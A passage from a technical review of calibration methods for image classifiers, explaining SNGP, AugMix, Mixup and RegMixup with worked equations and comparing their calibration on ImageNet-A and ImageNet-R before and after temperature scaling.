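where $\sigma^2$ sets the overall variance and $\sigma$ is the kernel amplitude. Two images at distance 1 have a correlation of 0.61, and at distance 3 it is 0.01. Near training images, the data determine the logits and their variance is small. Far away, the logits return to zero and the variance to its maximum, which pushes the prediction towards uniform.

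This works only if the features $h$ reflect real differences between images, so SNGP applies spectral normalisation to the hidden layers. At each training step, it estimates the spectral norm of each weight matrix $W$, the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. If the estimate $\hat\lambda$ exceeds a chosen limit $c$, SNGP multiplies $W$ by $c/\hat\lambda$. For example, with $\hat\lambda = 3$ and $c = 1.5$, it halves every weight in $W$.

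An exact Gaussian process would need the kernel between every pair of training images, about 1.6 trillion numbers for ImageNet. SNGP approximates it with random Fourier features:

$$\phi(h) = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{D}}\,\cos(W_0 h + b_0)$$

The matrix $W_0$ and the offsets $b_0$ are random and stay fixed during training. $D$ is the number of random features, 1,024 in the experiments. The product $\phi(h)^\top\phi(h')$ approximates $k(h, h')$. The logit for class $k$ is $\phi(h)^\top\beta_k$, and the network learns the weights $\beta_k$ along with its hidden layers in the usual way.

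Next comes the Laplace approximation, which treats the output weights as uncertain and gives them a Gaussian distribution centred on their trained values. For two classes and a prior variance of 1, the covariance $\Sigma$ follows from one last pass through the training set:

$$v(x) = \phi(x)^\top\,\Sigma\,\phi(x), \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = I + \sum_{i} w_i\,\phi(x_i)\,\phi(x_i)^\top, \qquad w_i = \hat p_i - \hat p_i^2$$

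Each training image $i$, with predicted probability $\hat p_i$, reduces the uncertainty in the direction of its own features. The variance $v(x)$ is therefore large for a test image whose features point in a direction few training images share. In a simplified case with two features, suppose 100 training images all have $\phi = (1, 0)$ and $\hat p = 0.9$. A test image with the same features has variance $1/(1 + 100 \times 0.09) = 0.1$, while one with $\phi = (0, 1)$ keeps the full prior variance of 1.

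The last step turns the logits and their variance into probabilities. Liu and colleagues use a mean-field formula that avoids random sampling:

$$p(y \mid x) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{\text{logit}(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda\,v(x)}}\right), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\pi}{8} \approx 0.393$$

For an image with logits 4, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and fox, the variance changes the result as follows:

| Variance $v(x)$ | Divisor | Cat | Dog | Fox |
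|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.838 | 0.118 | 0.044 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 0.792 | 0.145 | 0.062 |
| 7.64 | 2.00 | 0.629 | 0.231 | 0.140 |

### The kernel amplitude as a temperature

The mean-field formula is in effect temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each image, $T(x) = \sqrt{1 + \lambda v(x)}$. The last row of the table corresponds to $T(x) = 2$. Dividing the logits by $T(x)$ never changes the predicted label, and it never raises confidence because $T(x)$ is at least 1.

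Liu and colleagues note that the kernel amplitude $\sigma$ rescales the variance, so it works much like a temperature. They choose it by minimising NLL on a small set of held-out images from the training distribution, as Guo and colleagues do for temperature scaling. The two aren't equivalent, because a larger amplitude affects unfamiliar images more. Doubling the variances in the table lowers the confidence from 0.838 to 0.832 in the second row and from 0.629 to 0.558 in the last.

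Because the amplitude works this way, a fair comparison with SNGP also applies temperature scaling to the standard network. The amplitude, like a temperature fitted on unshifted images, may be too small after a shift.

### Doubts about spectral normalisation

The theoretical case for spectral normalisation concerns networks built from residual blocks, each of which adds a correction $g(x)$ to its input $x$. Suppose that every correction changes by at most $\alpha$ times the change in its input. Then $n$ such blocks keep the distance between the features of two images within these bounds:

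$$(1-\alpha)^n\, d(x, x') \;\le\; \lVert h(x) - h(x')\rVert \;\le\; (1+\alpha)^n\, d(x, x')$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the bounds for the 16 blocks of a ResNet-50 are 0.19 and 4.6. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the network may shrink a distance by a factor of $10^{16}$ or stretch it by a factor of 29,000, so the guarantee means very little. The theorem also requires as many features as inputs, but a ResNet-50 normally compresses about 150,000 pixel values into 2,048 features. Liu and colleagues accept that strictly preserving distance is impossible in practice and probably undesirable, because tight limits prevent the blocks from learning much. They tune $c$ on validation data.

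It is also unclear which distance the network preserves. Limiting the spectral norm controls Euclidean distance, which for images measures differences between pixel values. Moving a cat a few pixels to the left can change many pixel values without changing what the picture shows. Liu and colleagues argued in 2020 that the two-sided bound usually leads to semantically meaningful distances, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

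The strongest evidence for spectral normalisation comes from the experiment with points on a plane. With a Gaussian-process layer alone, uncertainty still depended on distance from the class boundary, but adding spectral normalisation made it depend on distance from the data. On real images the results are mixed. The table gives the ECE on ordinary test images, in per cent, with each component added separately. Like CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 is a set of small images, but it has 100 classes.

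| Network | CIFAR-10 (2020) | CIFAR-100 (2020) | CIFAR-10 (2022) | CIFAR-100 (2022) | ImageNet (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 2.3 | 8.5 | 2.8 | 10.7 | 3.2 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 2.5 | 9.8 | 2.7 | 11.1 | 7.9 |
| Gaussian-process layer only | 2.9 | 6.4 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| SNGP (both) | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.3 |

In the 2020 experiments, the Gaussian-process layer needed spectral normalisation to give good calibration. In the 2022 experiments, the layer alone produced nearly all of the improvement, and spectral normalisation alone more than doubled the ECE on ImageNet. The tuned kernel amplitude, which doesn't appear in the 2020 formulas, may explain part of the difference. If so, much of SNGP's better calibration comes from adjusting the overall level of confidence, and less from preserving distances.

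Gillis and Trappenberg cite *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), by Postels and colleagues, for the warning that uncertainty estimates from single-pass methods are sensitive to architecture and training. In *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification in Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Processes*, Meleti and Nirschl (2026) trained SNGP on images of stained brain tissue and tested whether it gave lower confidence to unfamiliar microscope images. They measured AUROC, which here is the chance that an unfamiliar image gets lower confidence than an ordinary one. For images of other kinds, such as blood cells and colon tissue, SNGP reached 0.845 to 0.961, compared with 0.497 to 0.857 for a standard network. For a second set of brain images with the same classes, SNGP scored 0.448, slightly below the standard network's 0.464, and both were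 worse than chance (0.5).

That second set resembles ImageNet-R in having familiar classes from a different source, although the shift was probably smaller. SNGP did detect the change between another pair of sets, white blood cells from two laboratories, with an AUROC of 0.981. The result thus depends on how far the new images lie from the old ones in the network's features. This is a particular concern for ImageNet-A. If a network classifies a stingray as a volcano because the picture's features resemble those of volcano photographs, the picture lies close to the training data and SNGP is unlikely to lower its confidence.

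### Replacing the softmax in the output layer

The mean-field formula is itself an approximation. The correct prediction is the average of the softmax over all logits that the Gaussian distribution allows, and this average has no exact formula. Sampling can estimate it, but adds noise and cost. Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, avoid the problem by replacing the softmax. One of their options applies the cumulative distribution function $\Phi$ of the standard normal distribution to each logit and then rescales the results to sum to 1. For a single logit with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, the average of $\Phi$ is exactly

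$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}\right)$$

and only the rescaling remains approximate. Each class can now have its own variance, so uncertainty can change the predicted label. A logit with mean 2 and variance 8 becomes $2/3$ inside $\Phi$, which places it below a logit with mean 1 and no variance.

Mucsányi and colleagues tested this option, and a similar one based on the sigmoid function, with SNGP and two other methods that give Gaussian logits. On ordinary ImageNet images, both options had lower ECE than the softmax with all three methods, without reducing accuracy. Part of the improvement came from training with a different loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and improved the networks even before the Gaussian layer was added.

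## How AugMix, Mixup and RegMixup change a network's confidence

AugMix, Mixup and RegMixup change the images a network trains on but not its architecture or softmax. AugMix penalises the network for giving different probabilities to altered copies of the same image. Mixup and RegMixup use blended labels to train it to be less than certain.

### Altered copies and a consistency penalty in AugMix

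As Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) explain in *AugMix*, a network that trains on a fixed set of distortions tends to memorise them and fail on others. Applying many random alterations in a row gives more variety but soon ruins the picture. AugMix therefore averages several short chains of alterations and blends the result with the original. For each training image $x$, the steps are:

1. Build three chains. For each one, pick one to three operations at random, such as rotating the picture, shifting it or reducing its number of colour levels, and apply them to $x$ in turn.
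2. Draw three random weights that add up to 1, and average the three altered pictures with these weights to get $x_{\text{aug}}$.
3. Draw a random number $m$ between 0 and 1, and compute the blend $m\,x + (1-m)\,x_{\text{aug}}$.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 to get a second blend.
5. Run the network on $x$ and on both blends, which gives three lists of class probabilities, $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$.

The network then minimises

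$$-\log p_0(y) + \lambda\,\text{JS}(p_0, p_1, p_2), \qquad \text{JS} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=0}^{2}\sum_k p_i(k)\log\frac{p_i(k)}{\bar p(k)}$$

where $y$ is the correct class, $\bar p$ is the average of the three lists and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much the lists differ. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct one 0.9 on the original and 0.7 and 0.5 on the blends. The average is 0.7 and the divergence is 0.068. If all three probabilities were 0.9, or all three were 0.5, the divergence would be zero.

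The penalty therefore ties the network's confidence on the original to its confidence on the blends, rather than favouring low confidence as such. In the example, the network can reduce the penalty by recognising the altered pictures better or by lowering its confidence on the original. The first term of the loss discourages the second option, so confidence should fall mainly on pictures that the network recognises only in their original form.

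Hendrycks and colleagues counted how often the predicted label changed from one frame to the next in short videos where a photograph gradually changes, for example by tilting or getting brighter. On CIFAR-10 videos, the label changed 4.3% of the time with standard networks and 1.6% with AugMix, averaged over four architectures. On ImageNet videos, AugMix reduced label changes by 42% when the picture shifted and by 40% when it rotated, both of which also occur in AugMix training. The reduction was larger for motion blur, at 52%, although the researchers had deliberately left blur out of AugMix's operations. This may be because averaging slightly shifted copies of a picture also blurs it. For Gaussian noise, the reduction was only 19%.

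Both parts of the method contribute. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, mixed copies without the penalty cut a wide ResNet's error from 26.9% to 13.1%, and adding the penalty cut it further to 11.2%. (A wide ResNet has more channels in each layer than an ordinary one.)

AugMix works only if the alterations leave the correct label unchanged. Hendrycks and colleagues show a picture of a bird whose class may change when its colours are swapped. AugMix's operations also cover a limited range of changes, and none of them turns a photograph into a painting or puts a stingray on a beach. There is therefore less reason to expect steadier predictions on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A than on images with mechanical distortions.

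On ordinary images, AugMix has at most a modest effect on calibration. Hendrycks and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 it reduced the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy, measured over bins of 100 predictions, from 5.7% to 3.6%. Pinto and colleagues found a smaller difference on the same images with a wide ResNet, whose AdaECE was 1.89% with AugMix and 2.27% without it. After temperature scaling, calibration was slightly worse with AugMix (1.67%) than without it (1.34%).

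### Blending two images and their labels

Mixup trains on blends of different pictures. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, draw two training images $x_i$ and $x_j$ at random and combine them pixel by pixel:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Each label $y$ is a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. For example, a three-pixel picture of a cat might have brightness values 200, 100 and 40, and a three-pixel picture of a dog might have 0, 60 and 240. With $\lambda = 0.7$, their blend has values 140, 88 and 100, and its label is 0.7 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0 for "fox".

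The number $\lambda$ comes from a Beta$(\alpha, \alpha)$ distribution, which is symmetric around 0.5. A single setting, $\alpha$, determines how strongly the pictures mix. When $\alpha$ is close to zero, $\lambda$ is nearly always close to 0 or 1, and Mixup approaches ordinary training. When $\alpha = 1$, all values of $\lambda$ are equally likely. When $\alpha$ is large, most blends are close to half and half. The properties of the Beta distribution give these figures:

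| $\alpha$ | Average share of the heavier picture | Blends in which one picture exceeds 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94% | 88% |
| 0.3 | 87% | 71% |
| 1 | 75% | 40% |
| 10 | 59% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 56% | under 0.01% |

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues wanted the network's output to change linearly between training images, because they expected this to reduce erratic predictions away from those images. On ImageNet, values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.4 raised accuracy, while large values made the network underfit. The benefit grew with longer training. Mixup lowered a ResNet-50's error from 23.5% to 23.3% after 90 passes through the data, and from 23.6% to 22.1% after 200.

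### Why soft labels lower confidence on every image

For the blend of cat and dog, the loss is $-0.7\log p_{\text{cat}} - 0.3\log p_{\text{dog}}$. It reaches its minimum of 0.61 when the network gives cat 0.7 and dog 0.3. If the network gives cat 0.99 and the other two classes 0.005 each, the loss is 1.60. In ordinary training, the loss keeps falling as confidence in the correct class rises, but Mixup penalises confidence above a certain point, which is 0.7 for cat in this example.

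The effect extends to unmixed pictures because the network practically never sees one in training, since $\lambda$ is almost never exactly 0 or 1, and because a picture with 3% of another mixed in looks much like an unmixed one. If a network could identify the heavier picture in a blend but couldn't tell how much of the other was present, its best confidence with $\alpha = 0.3$ would be about 0.87 on every image, even easy ones. Real networks can partly detect the mixing, so the actual reduction is smaller. *Pushing Boundaries* (2024), which examines the geometry of features in Mixup-trained networks, describes $\lambda$ as a gauge of the network's confidence.

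Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, tested whether Mixup's calibration benefit comes from the blended pictures or the soft labels. They blended pictures as usual but gave each blend only the label of the picture with the larger weight. The benefit did not appear, so it depends on the soft labels.

### Early evidence that Mixup improves calibration

Thulasidasan and colleagues were the first to study Mixup's effect on calibration, and they found that weak mixing clearly improved it. The table gives the ECE they measured for an 18-layer ResNet.

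| Training | CIFAR-10 ECE (%) | CIFAR-100 ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Mixup, $\alpha = 0.4$ (CIFAR-10) or 0.5 (CIFAR-100) | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Mixup, $\alpha = 1$ | 10.0 | 9.1 |

With $\alpha = 1$, the network was underconfident, although its accuracy was almost the same as with weaker mixing. With weaker mixing, the network remained better calibrated than the standard network through 1,000 passes over the data, long after the standard network had fitted its training images almost perfectly.

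In the AugMix experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, networks trained with Mixup were worse calibrated than standard networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 images in all four architectures. Their root-mean-square calibration error averaged 13.9%, compared with 5.7%. Strong mixing would produce such a result. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) also reports an early objection that the uncertainty in blended images affects calibration, so Mixup does not necessarily improve it.

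### When theory predicts an improvement

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, analysed a simple model in which the effect can be calculated. Two equally common classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, produce inputs $x$ with $p$ coordinates, scattered around $y\theta^*$ with variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate. The classifier estimates $\theta^*$ from $n$ training examples:

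$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i, \qquad P(y = 1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\hat\theta^\top x/\sigma^2}}$$

Each coordinate of $\hat\theta$ contains some random error. Together these errors add about $\sigma^2 p/n$ to its squared length, which makes the classifier overconfident. For large $n$ and $p$, one can calculate that multiplying $\hat\theta$ by the following factor would calibrate it:

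$$s = \frac{\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2 + \sigma^2 p/n}$$

Mixup replaces each $y_i x_i$ with a blended label times a blended input. If the training set has equal numbers of both classes, averaging over all pairs and all values of $\lambda$ gives

$$\hat\theta_{\text{mix}} = \frac{\alpha+1}{2\alpha+1}\,\hat\theta.$$

For $\alpha = 1$, Mixup thus shrinks $\hat\theta$ to two thirds of its length. If $\lVert\theta^*\rVert = \sigma = 1$ and there are two training examples per coordinate, then $s$ is also two thirds, and Mixup calibrates the classifier exactly. With 100 examples per coordinate, $s$ is 0.99, and the same amount of mixing makes the classifier underconfident.

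Zhang, Deng and colleagues proved that a suitable $\alpha$ lowers ECE when $p$ is comparable to $n$, and that any fixed $\alpha$ raises it when $p/n$ is close to zero. In experiments with fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Mixup with $\alpha = 1$ likewise lowered the ECE of large networks and could raise that of small ones.

Another of their theorems covers covariate shift. If the test inputs lie around $y\theta'$ instead of $y\theta^*$, Mixup still lowers ECE as long as $(\theta' - \theta^*)^\top\theta^* \le p/(2n)$. This condition excludes only shifts that make the classes considerably easier to separate. A shift that makes them harder to separate increases overconfidence, so lowering confidence helps even more. However, the theorem is about two clouds of points, which are very different from photographs and paintings.

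*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives an even simpler example of how Mixup can do harm. A logistic model has one input, either −1 or 1, and the correct answer is "yes" in a quarter of cases at −1 and three quarters at 1. Ordinary training reproduces both frequencies exactly. Mixup adds blended inputs whose average labels lie on a straight line between the two, but the logistic curve is S-shaped, so the best fit has a lower slope. If the two inputs are equally common and $\alpha = 1$, confidence falls only slightly, from 0.750 to about 0.748.

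In the model with two clouds of points, shrinking $\hat\theta$ by a constant is the same as temperature scaling, with $T = 1.5$ for $\alpha = 1$. The theory therefore explains why Mixup improves an uncorrected network, but gives no reason to expect it to outperform a standard network with a well-chosen temperature.

### Calibration after temperature scaling

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration* and found that Mixup usually makes networks "less calibratable". Their appendix reports AdaECE after temperature scaling, averaged here over four ResNets (six for Tiny-ImageNet). SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. The Mixup columns give the change from the standard network in percentage points, so positive numbers mean worse calibration.

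| Images | Standard network (%) | Mixup, $\alpha = 0.1$ | Mixup, $\alpha = 0.5$ | Mixup, $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.99 | +0.42 | +0.62 | +0.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.73 | +1.30 | +1.06 | +0.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.45 | −0.80 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1.36 | +0.22 | +0.35 | +0.53 |

Weak mixing gave the best calibration in the experiments of Thulasidasan and colleagues, but it did the most harm on CIFAR-10 once the networks had been temperature-scaled. The results don't contradict each other, because Thulasidasan and colleagues left temperature scaling out of their calibration comparison.

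A single temperature can undo Mixup's effect on confidence only if Mixup lowers confidence in the same way on every image. Suppose a two-class network is right on 99% of easy images and 70% of hard ones, but Mixup has reduced its confidence to 85% and 65%. A temperature of 0.38 raises the 85% to the correct 99%, but it also raises the 65% to 84%, far above the network's 70% accuracy on hard images. Wang and colleagues say Mixup harms calibration because it penalizes confidence.

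Pinto and colleagues report more varied results, including some for RegMixup. The table shows AdaECE in per cent before and after temperature scaling, with $\alpha = 0.3$ for Mixup.

| Network and images | Standard, before | Standard, after | Mixup, before | Mixup, after | RegMixup, before | RegMixup, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 2.27 | 1.34 | 2.23 | 1.16 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
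| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 5.30 | 3.84 | 3.60 | 1.98 | 2.47 | 1.76 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 3.02 | 1.45 | 2.87 | 2.17 | 1.40 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 9.47 | 2.94 | 7.47 | 7.47 | 3.92 | 1.53 |

After temperature scaling, Mixup still does better than the standard network with the wide ResNet but worse with the ResNet-50. One of the two Mixup figures in the last row may be a mistake, because they are identical even though the fitted temperature was 1.21. On CIFAR-10, the best temperatures for Mixup were 0.73 and 0.82. Both are below 1, which means that the networks were underconfident, even with fairly weak mixing.

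In the same study, Mixup lowered a ResNet-50's AdaECE on ordinary ImageNet images from 4.90% to 2.28% before temperature scaling, but only from 1.81% to 1.29% after it. Most of the improvement came from a general reduction in confidence. Together, these results suggest that Mixup reliably corrects overconfidence when the mixing is weak, but that its effect after temperature scaling depends on the dataset and the network and is often harmful.

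### Clean and strongly mixed images together in RegMixup

RegMixup deals with the lack of unmixed pictures by putting them back. For each training image $x_i$, it adds the ordinary loss and the Mixup loss:

$$\text{CE}(p(x_i),\, y_i) + \eta\,\text{CE}(p(\tilde x_i),\, \tilde y_i), \qquad \text{CE}(p, y) = -\sum_k y_k \log p_k$$

Here $p(x)$ is the network's list of probabilities for image $x$, and $\tilde x_i$ is a blend of $x_i$ with another image from the same batch. Pinto and colleagues set $\eta = 1$, which gives the two terms equal weight.

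When $\alpha$ was chosen by accuracy on held-out images, Mixup did best with 0.1 on ImageNet and 0.3 on the CIFAR sets, while RegMixup did best with 10 on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 and 20 on CIFAR-10. Mixup can't use such large values because nearly all its training pictures would be close to half-and-half blends, which look nothing like the test pictures. On ImageNet, its accuracy fell from 77.10% with $\alpha = 0.1$ to 71.51% with $\alpha = 20$. RegMixup avoids this problem because it always includes clean pictures in training. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 10 lowered Mixup's accuracy from 79.60% to 75.76% but raised RegMixup's from 79.84% to 80.65%.

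The large $\alpha$ also separates the two tasks that the network has to learn. The ordinary loss pushes confidence towards 1 on clean pictures, whose labels are certain. A typical blend has a label split almost evenly between two classes, so the best prediction gives each about 0.5. With $\alpha = 10$, one picture makes up more than 80% of the blend in only 0.3% of cases, so the network rarely gets a soft label for something that looks like a clean picture. In Mixup with $\alpha = 0.1$, one picture makes up more than 80% of the blend in 88% of cases.

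Pinto and colleagues measured predictive entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one class and highest when it is spread evenly. They took 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 images from different classes and made 20 blends of each pair, ranging from entirely one image to entirely the other. A standard wide ResNet had low entropy throughout, so it was confident even about half-and-half blends. Mixup gave higher entropy for almost all blends, including those close to clean images. With RegMixup, entropy was low at both ends and high in between. Mixup did worse than a standard network at out-of-distribution detection because its entropy was high on familiar images too.

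RegMixup had the lowest AdaECE in every row of the table above, both before and after temperature scaling, so its advantage on CIFAR images doesn't come only from lower average confidence. Whether the uncertainty it learns carries over to natural shifts is less certain, because a naturally shifted image, such as a painting of a cat, doesn't resemble an average of two photographs. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) similarly argues that pixel mixing in general produces images so unlike real pictures that what networks learn about confidence from them transfers poorly.

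### Other repairs to Mixup

*Beyond One-Hot Labels* proposes training on images that combine features of two classes in one complete object, instead of blending the pixels of two pictures. *RankMixup* (Noh, Park and colleagues, 2023) trains the network on rankings of confidence and relies less on the exact proportions in the labels, because a picture that takes 70% of its pixel brightness from a cat photo may not look 70% like a cat. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) varies the strength of mixing according to the images in each pair.

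Wang and colleagues keep the blended pictures but go back to the original labels. They blend each pair twice, with different proportions, and assume that the network's outputs blend in the same proportions as its inputs. For example, suppose the first picture makes up 80% of one blend and 30% of the other, and the network's logits for "cat" are 4.2 and 2.2. Writing $a$ and $b$ for the logits of the two unmixed pictures gives

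$$0.8a + 0.2b = 4.2, \qquad 0.3a + 0.7b = 2.2,$$

so $a = 5$ and $b = 1$. The network computes its loss from these recovered logits and the ordinary labels, which removes the penalty on confidence. After temperature scaling, three versions of the method had an average AdaECE that was 0.01 to 0.22 percentage points below the standard network's on CIFAR-10, and 0.27 to 0.78 points below it on CIFAR-100.

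Another approach corrects the output layer after the main training, whether or not that training used Mixup. Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking*, freeze the rest of the network and train a new output classifier while randomly switching off some of its weights. They start by keeping half the weights, then adjust this share after each pass through the data according to the gap between average confidence and a scaled-down training accuracy. Unlike methods that only lower confidence, this one also aims to correct underconfidence, which Mixup can cause.

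### Training costs

None of the three methods makes predictions slower than those of a standard network. Training does take longer, by the following factors according to Pinto and colleagues:

| Method | Training time relative to a standard network |
|---|---|
| Mixup | about 1.2 |
| RegMixup | almost 1.5 |
| AugMix | almost 4 |
| Deep ensemble of five networks | 5 |

Training with AugMix takes a lot of compute, partly because the network has to process three versions of every picture. Networks can also be harder to train with AugMix. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the error on ImageNet-C hardly changed when they varied AugMix's own settings, such as the number of chains. But Pinto and colleagues found the method sensitive to the rest of the training procedure, and could not train a ResNet-50 with AugMix to competitive accuracy on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

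## The controlled comparisons on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R

Two studies together test all four methods on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. Pinto and colleagues compared Mixup, RegMixup, AugMix and a deep ensemble with a standard network, but left out SNGP because of the computation it would have needed. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (Fortuin, Collier and colleagues, 2021) tested SNGP on both datasets, but not the other three methods. Both groups trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet alone, but they appear to have scored the models on different lists of classes, so their results cannot be combined into a single ranking.

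### Training and tuning in the RegMixup study

Pinto and colleagues trained each ResNet-50 for 100 passes through ImageNet, using 224 by 224 pixel images in batches of 128. They cropped and mirrored the training images at random and varied their colours. Their ensemble has five members. The results are averages over five random seeds, without error bars.

They tuned the methods on the held-out tenth of ImageNet's ordinary test images (about 5,000) and tried temperatures from 0.1 to 10 in steps of 0.001. The best temperatures were 1.06 for Mixup, 1.14 for RegMixup, 1.19 for the standard network and 1.29 for the ensemble. All are above 1, so all four methods were overconfident on ordinary images.

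Pinto and colleagues argue that nobody should tune a method on shifted images, because users would not have those images in advance. Their temperature-scaled results therefore show how well a temperature fitted on ordinary photographs works on shifted images.

Pinto and colleagues say they trained all their ImageNet networks with timm, a library of image models, but they also report using AugMix's original code and training procedure. Some of the difference between AugMix and the other methods may come from this. For the ensemble, they averaged the logits of the five networks and then divided by the temperature, whereas a deep ensemble normally averages probabilities. They describe this as part of temperature scaling, so the unscaled ensemble may have averaged probabilities.

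The study does include SNGP on CIFAR images, with a wide ResNet. Pinto and colleagues also tried a ResNet-50 on CIFAR but could not get SNGP to a competitive accuracy. A larger constant $\lambda$ in the mean-field formula improved out-of-distribution detection but made the network underconfident. They found no obvious way to tune $\lambda$, so they replaced the formula with random sampling.

### Calibration before and after temperature scaling

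The standard network classified 36.4% of ImageNet-R correctly, and RegMixup raised this to 39.76%. On ImageNet-A, RegMixup classified 5.96% of images correctly. The table gives AdaECE in per cent.

| Method | ImageNet-R, before scaling | ImageNet-R, after scaling | ImageNet-A, before scaling | ImageNet-A, after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 20.48 | 13.56 | 52.30 | 44.90 |
| Mixup | 14.70 | 12.08 | 47.41 | 44.63 |
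| RegMixup | 17.42 | 13.30 | 45.65 | 41.18 |
| AugMix | 19.13 | 11.24 | 51.35 | 42.83 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 17.32 | 13.55 | 51.64 | 42.88 |

Temperature scaling reduced every method's calibration error on both sets, even though the temperatures were fitted on ordinary photographs. It cut the standard network's error by a third on ImageNet-R and by a seventh on ImageNet-A. The remaining errors are very large compared with the scaled standard network's AdaECE of 1.81% on ordinary photographs.

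A standard network with temperature scaling did better than any of the four methods without it. Its 13.56% on ImageNet-R is below Mixup's unscaled 14.70%, and its 44.90% on ImageNet-A is below RegMixup's unscaled 45.65%. Someone with a trained network and a few thousand labelled photographs can therefore gain more by fitting the temperature, a single number, than by retraining with any of these methods and not scaling.

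The choice of bins hardly matters on these two sets. After scaling, ECE with ordinary bins differs from AdaECE by at most 0.07 percentage points. The ranking changes only on ImageNet-R, where the practically tied ensemble and standard network swap places. The networks are overconfident at nearly every level of confidence, so the gaps in the bins all have the same sign and add up to average confidence minus accuracy, wherever the bin edges lie.

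### How temperature scaling changes the order

The next table gives each method's advantage over the standard network in percentage points of AdaECE, with temperature scaling applied to both or to neither.

| Method | ImageNet-R, neither scaled | ImageNet-R, both scaled | ImageNet-A, neither scaled | ImageNet-A, both scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 5.78 | 1.48 | 4.89 | 0.27 |
| RegMixup | 3.06 | 0.26 | 6.65 | 3.72 |
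| AugMix | 1.35 | 2.32 | 0.95 | 2.07 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 3.16 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 2.02 |

On ImageNet-R, Mixup is best before temperature scaling and AugMix is best after it. Scaling removes about three quarters of Mixup's advantage over the standard network on ImageNet-R and nearly all of it on ImageNet-A. Training on soft labels had already lowered Mixup's confidence by roughly as much as scaling would have, so scaling helped it little (its best temperature was 1.06) and helped the standard network more.

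AugMix shows the opposite pattern. Before scaling, it was almost as overconfident as the standard network on ordinary photographs, with an AdaECE of 4.28% compared with 4.90%. Scaling removed this overconfidence, and an advantage then appeared on both shifted sets. AugMix must therefore change more than the general level of confidence, although some of the change may be in accuracy.

RegMixup is best on ImageNet-A both before and after scaling, but its advantage almost disappears on ImageNet-R. If RegMixup simply made the network less confident on unfamiliar images, one might expect a larger advantage on ImageNet-R, because paintings and toys look less like the training photographs than the pictures in ImageNet-A do.

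Some of these differences are too small to interpret. Fortuin and colleagues trained ten standard ResNet-50s and found a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points in the average ECE on each set. If Pinto and colleagues' networks varied as much, the difference between two five-seed averages would have a standard error of about 0.2 points. The scaled advantages of RegMixup and the ensemble on ImageNet-R, and of Mixup on ImageNet-A, would then be indistinguishable from zero or close to it. AugMix's 2.32 points and RegMixup's 3.72 points are far larger than this standard error. The estimate covers only random variation between training runs, not differences in how well each group tuned each method.

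The ensemble's figures are odd. For the standard network, Mixup, RegMixup and AugMix, the reductions in AdaECE from temperature scaling differed by only 0.2 to 0.6 points between the two sets. For the ensemble, scaling reduced AdaECE by 3.77 points on ImageNet-R and 8.76 on ImageNet-A. The ensemble also needed a higher temperature than a single network, although it was better calibrated before scaling. A switch from averaging probabilities to averaging logits could explain the higher temperature, because averaged logits can give higher confidence, but it would not explain why the effect of scaling differs so much between the two sets. The ensemble's two-point advantage on ImageNet-A is therefore less certain than its size suggests.

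### Three other ImageNet test sets in the same study

Pinto and colleagues also tested on ordinary ImageNet photographs and two more shifted sets, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch. *Validation and Benchmark Results*, a results page from the timm library, describes ImageNet-V2 as 10,000 images sampled about ten years after the originals, with care taken to repeat the original selection process. ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 sketches and doodles, mostly in one colour. The table again gives AdaECE in per cent, before and after temperature scaling.

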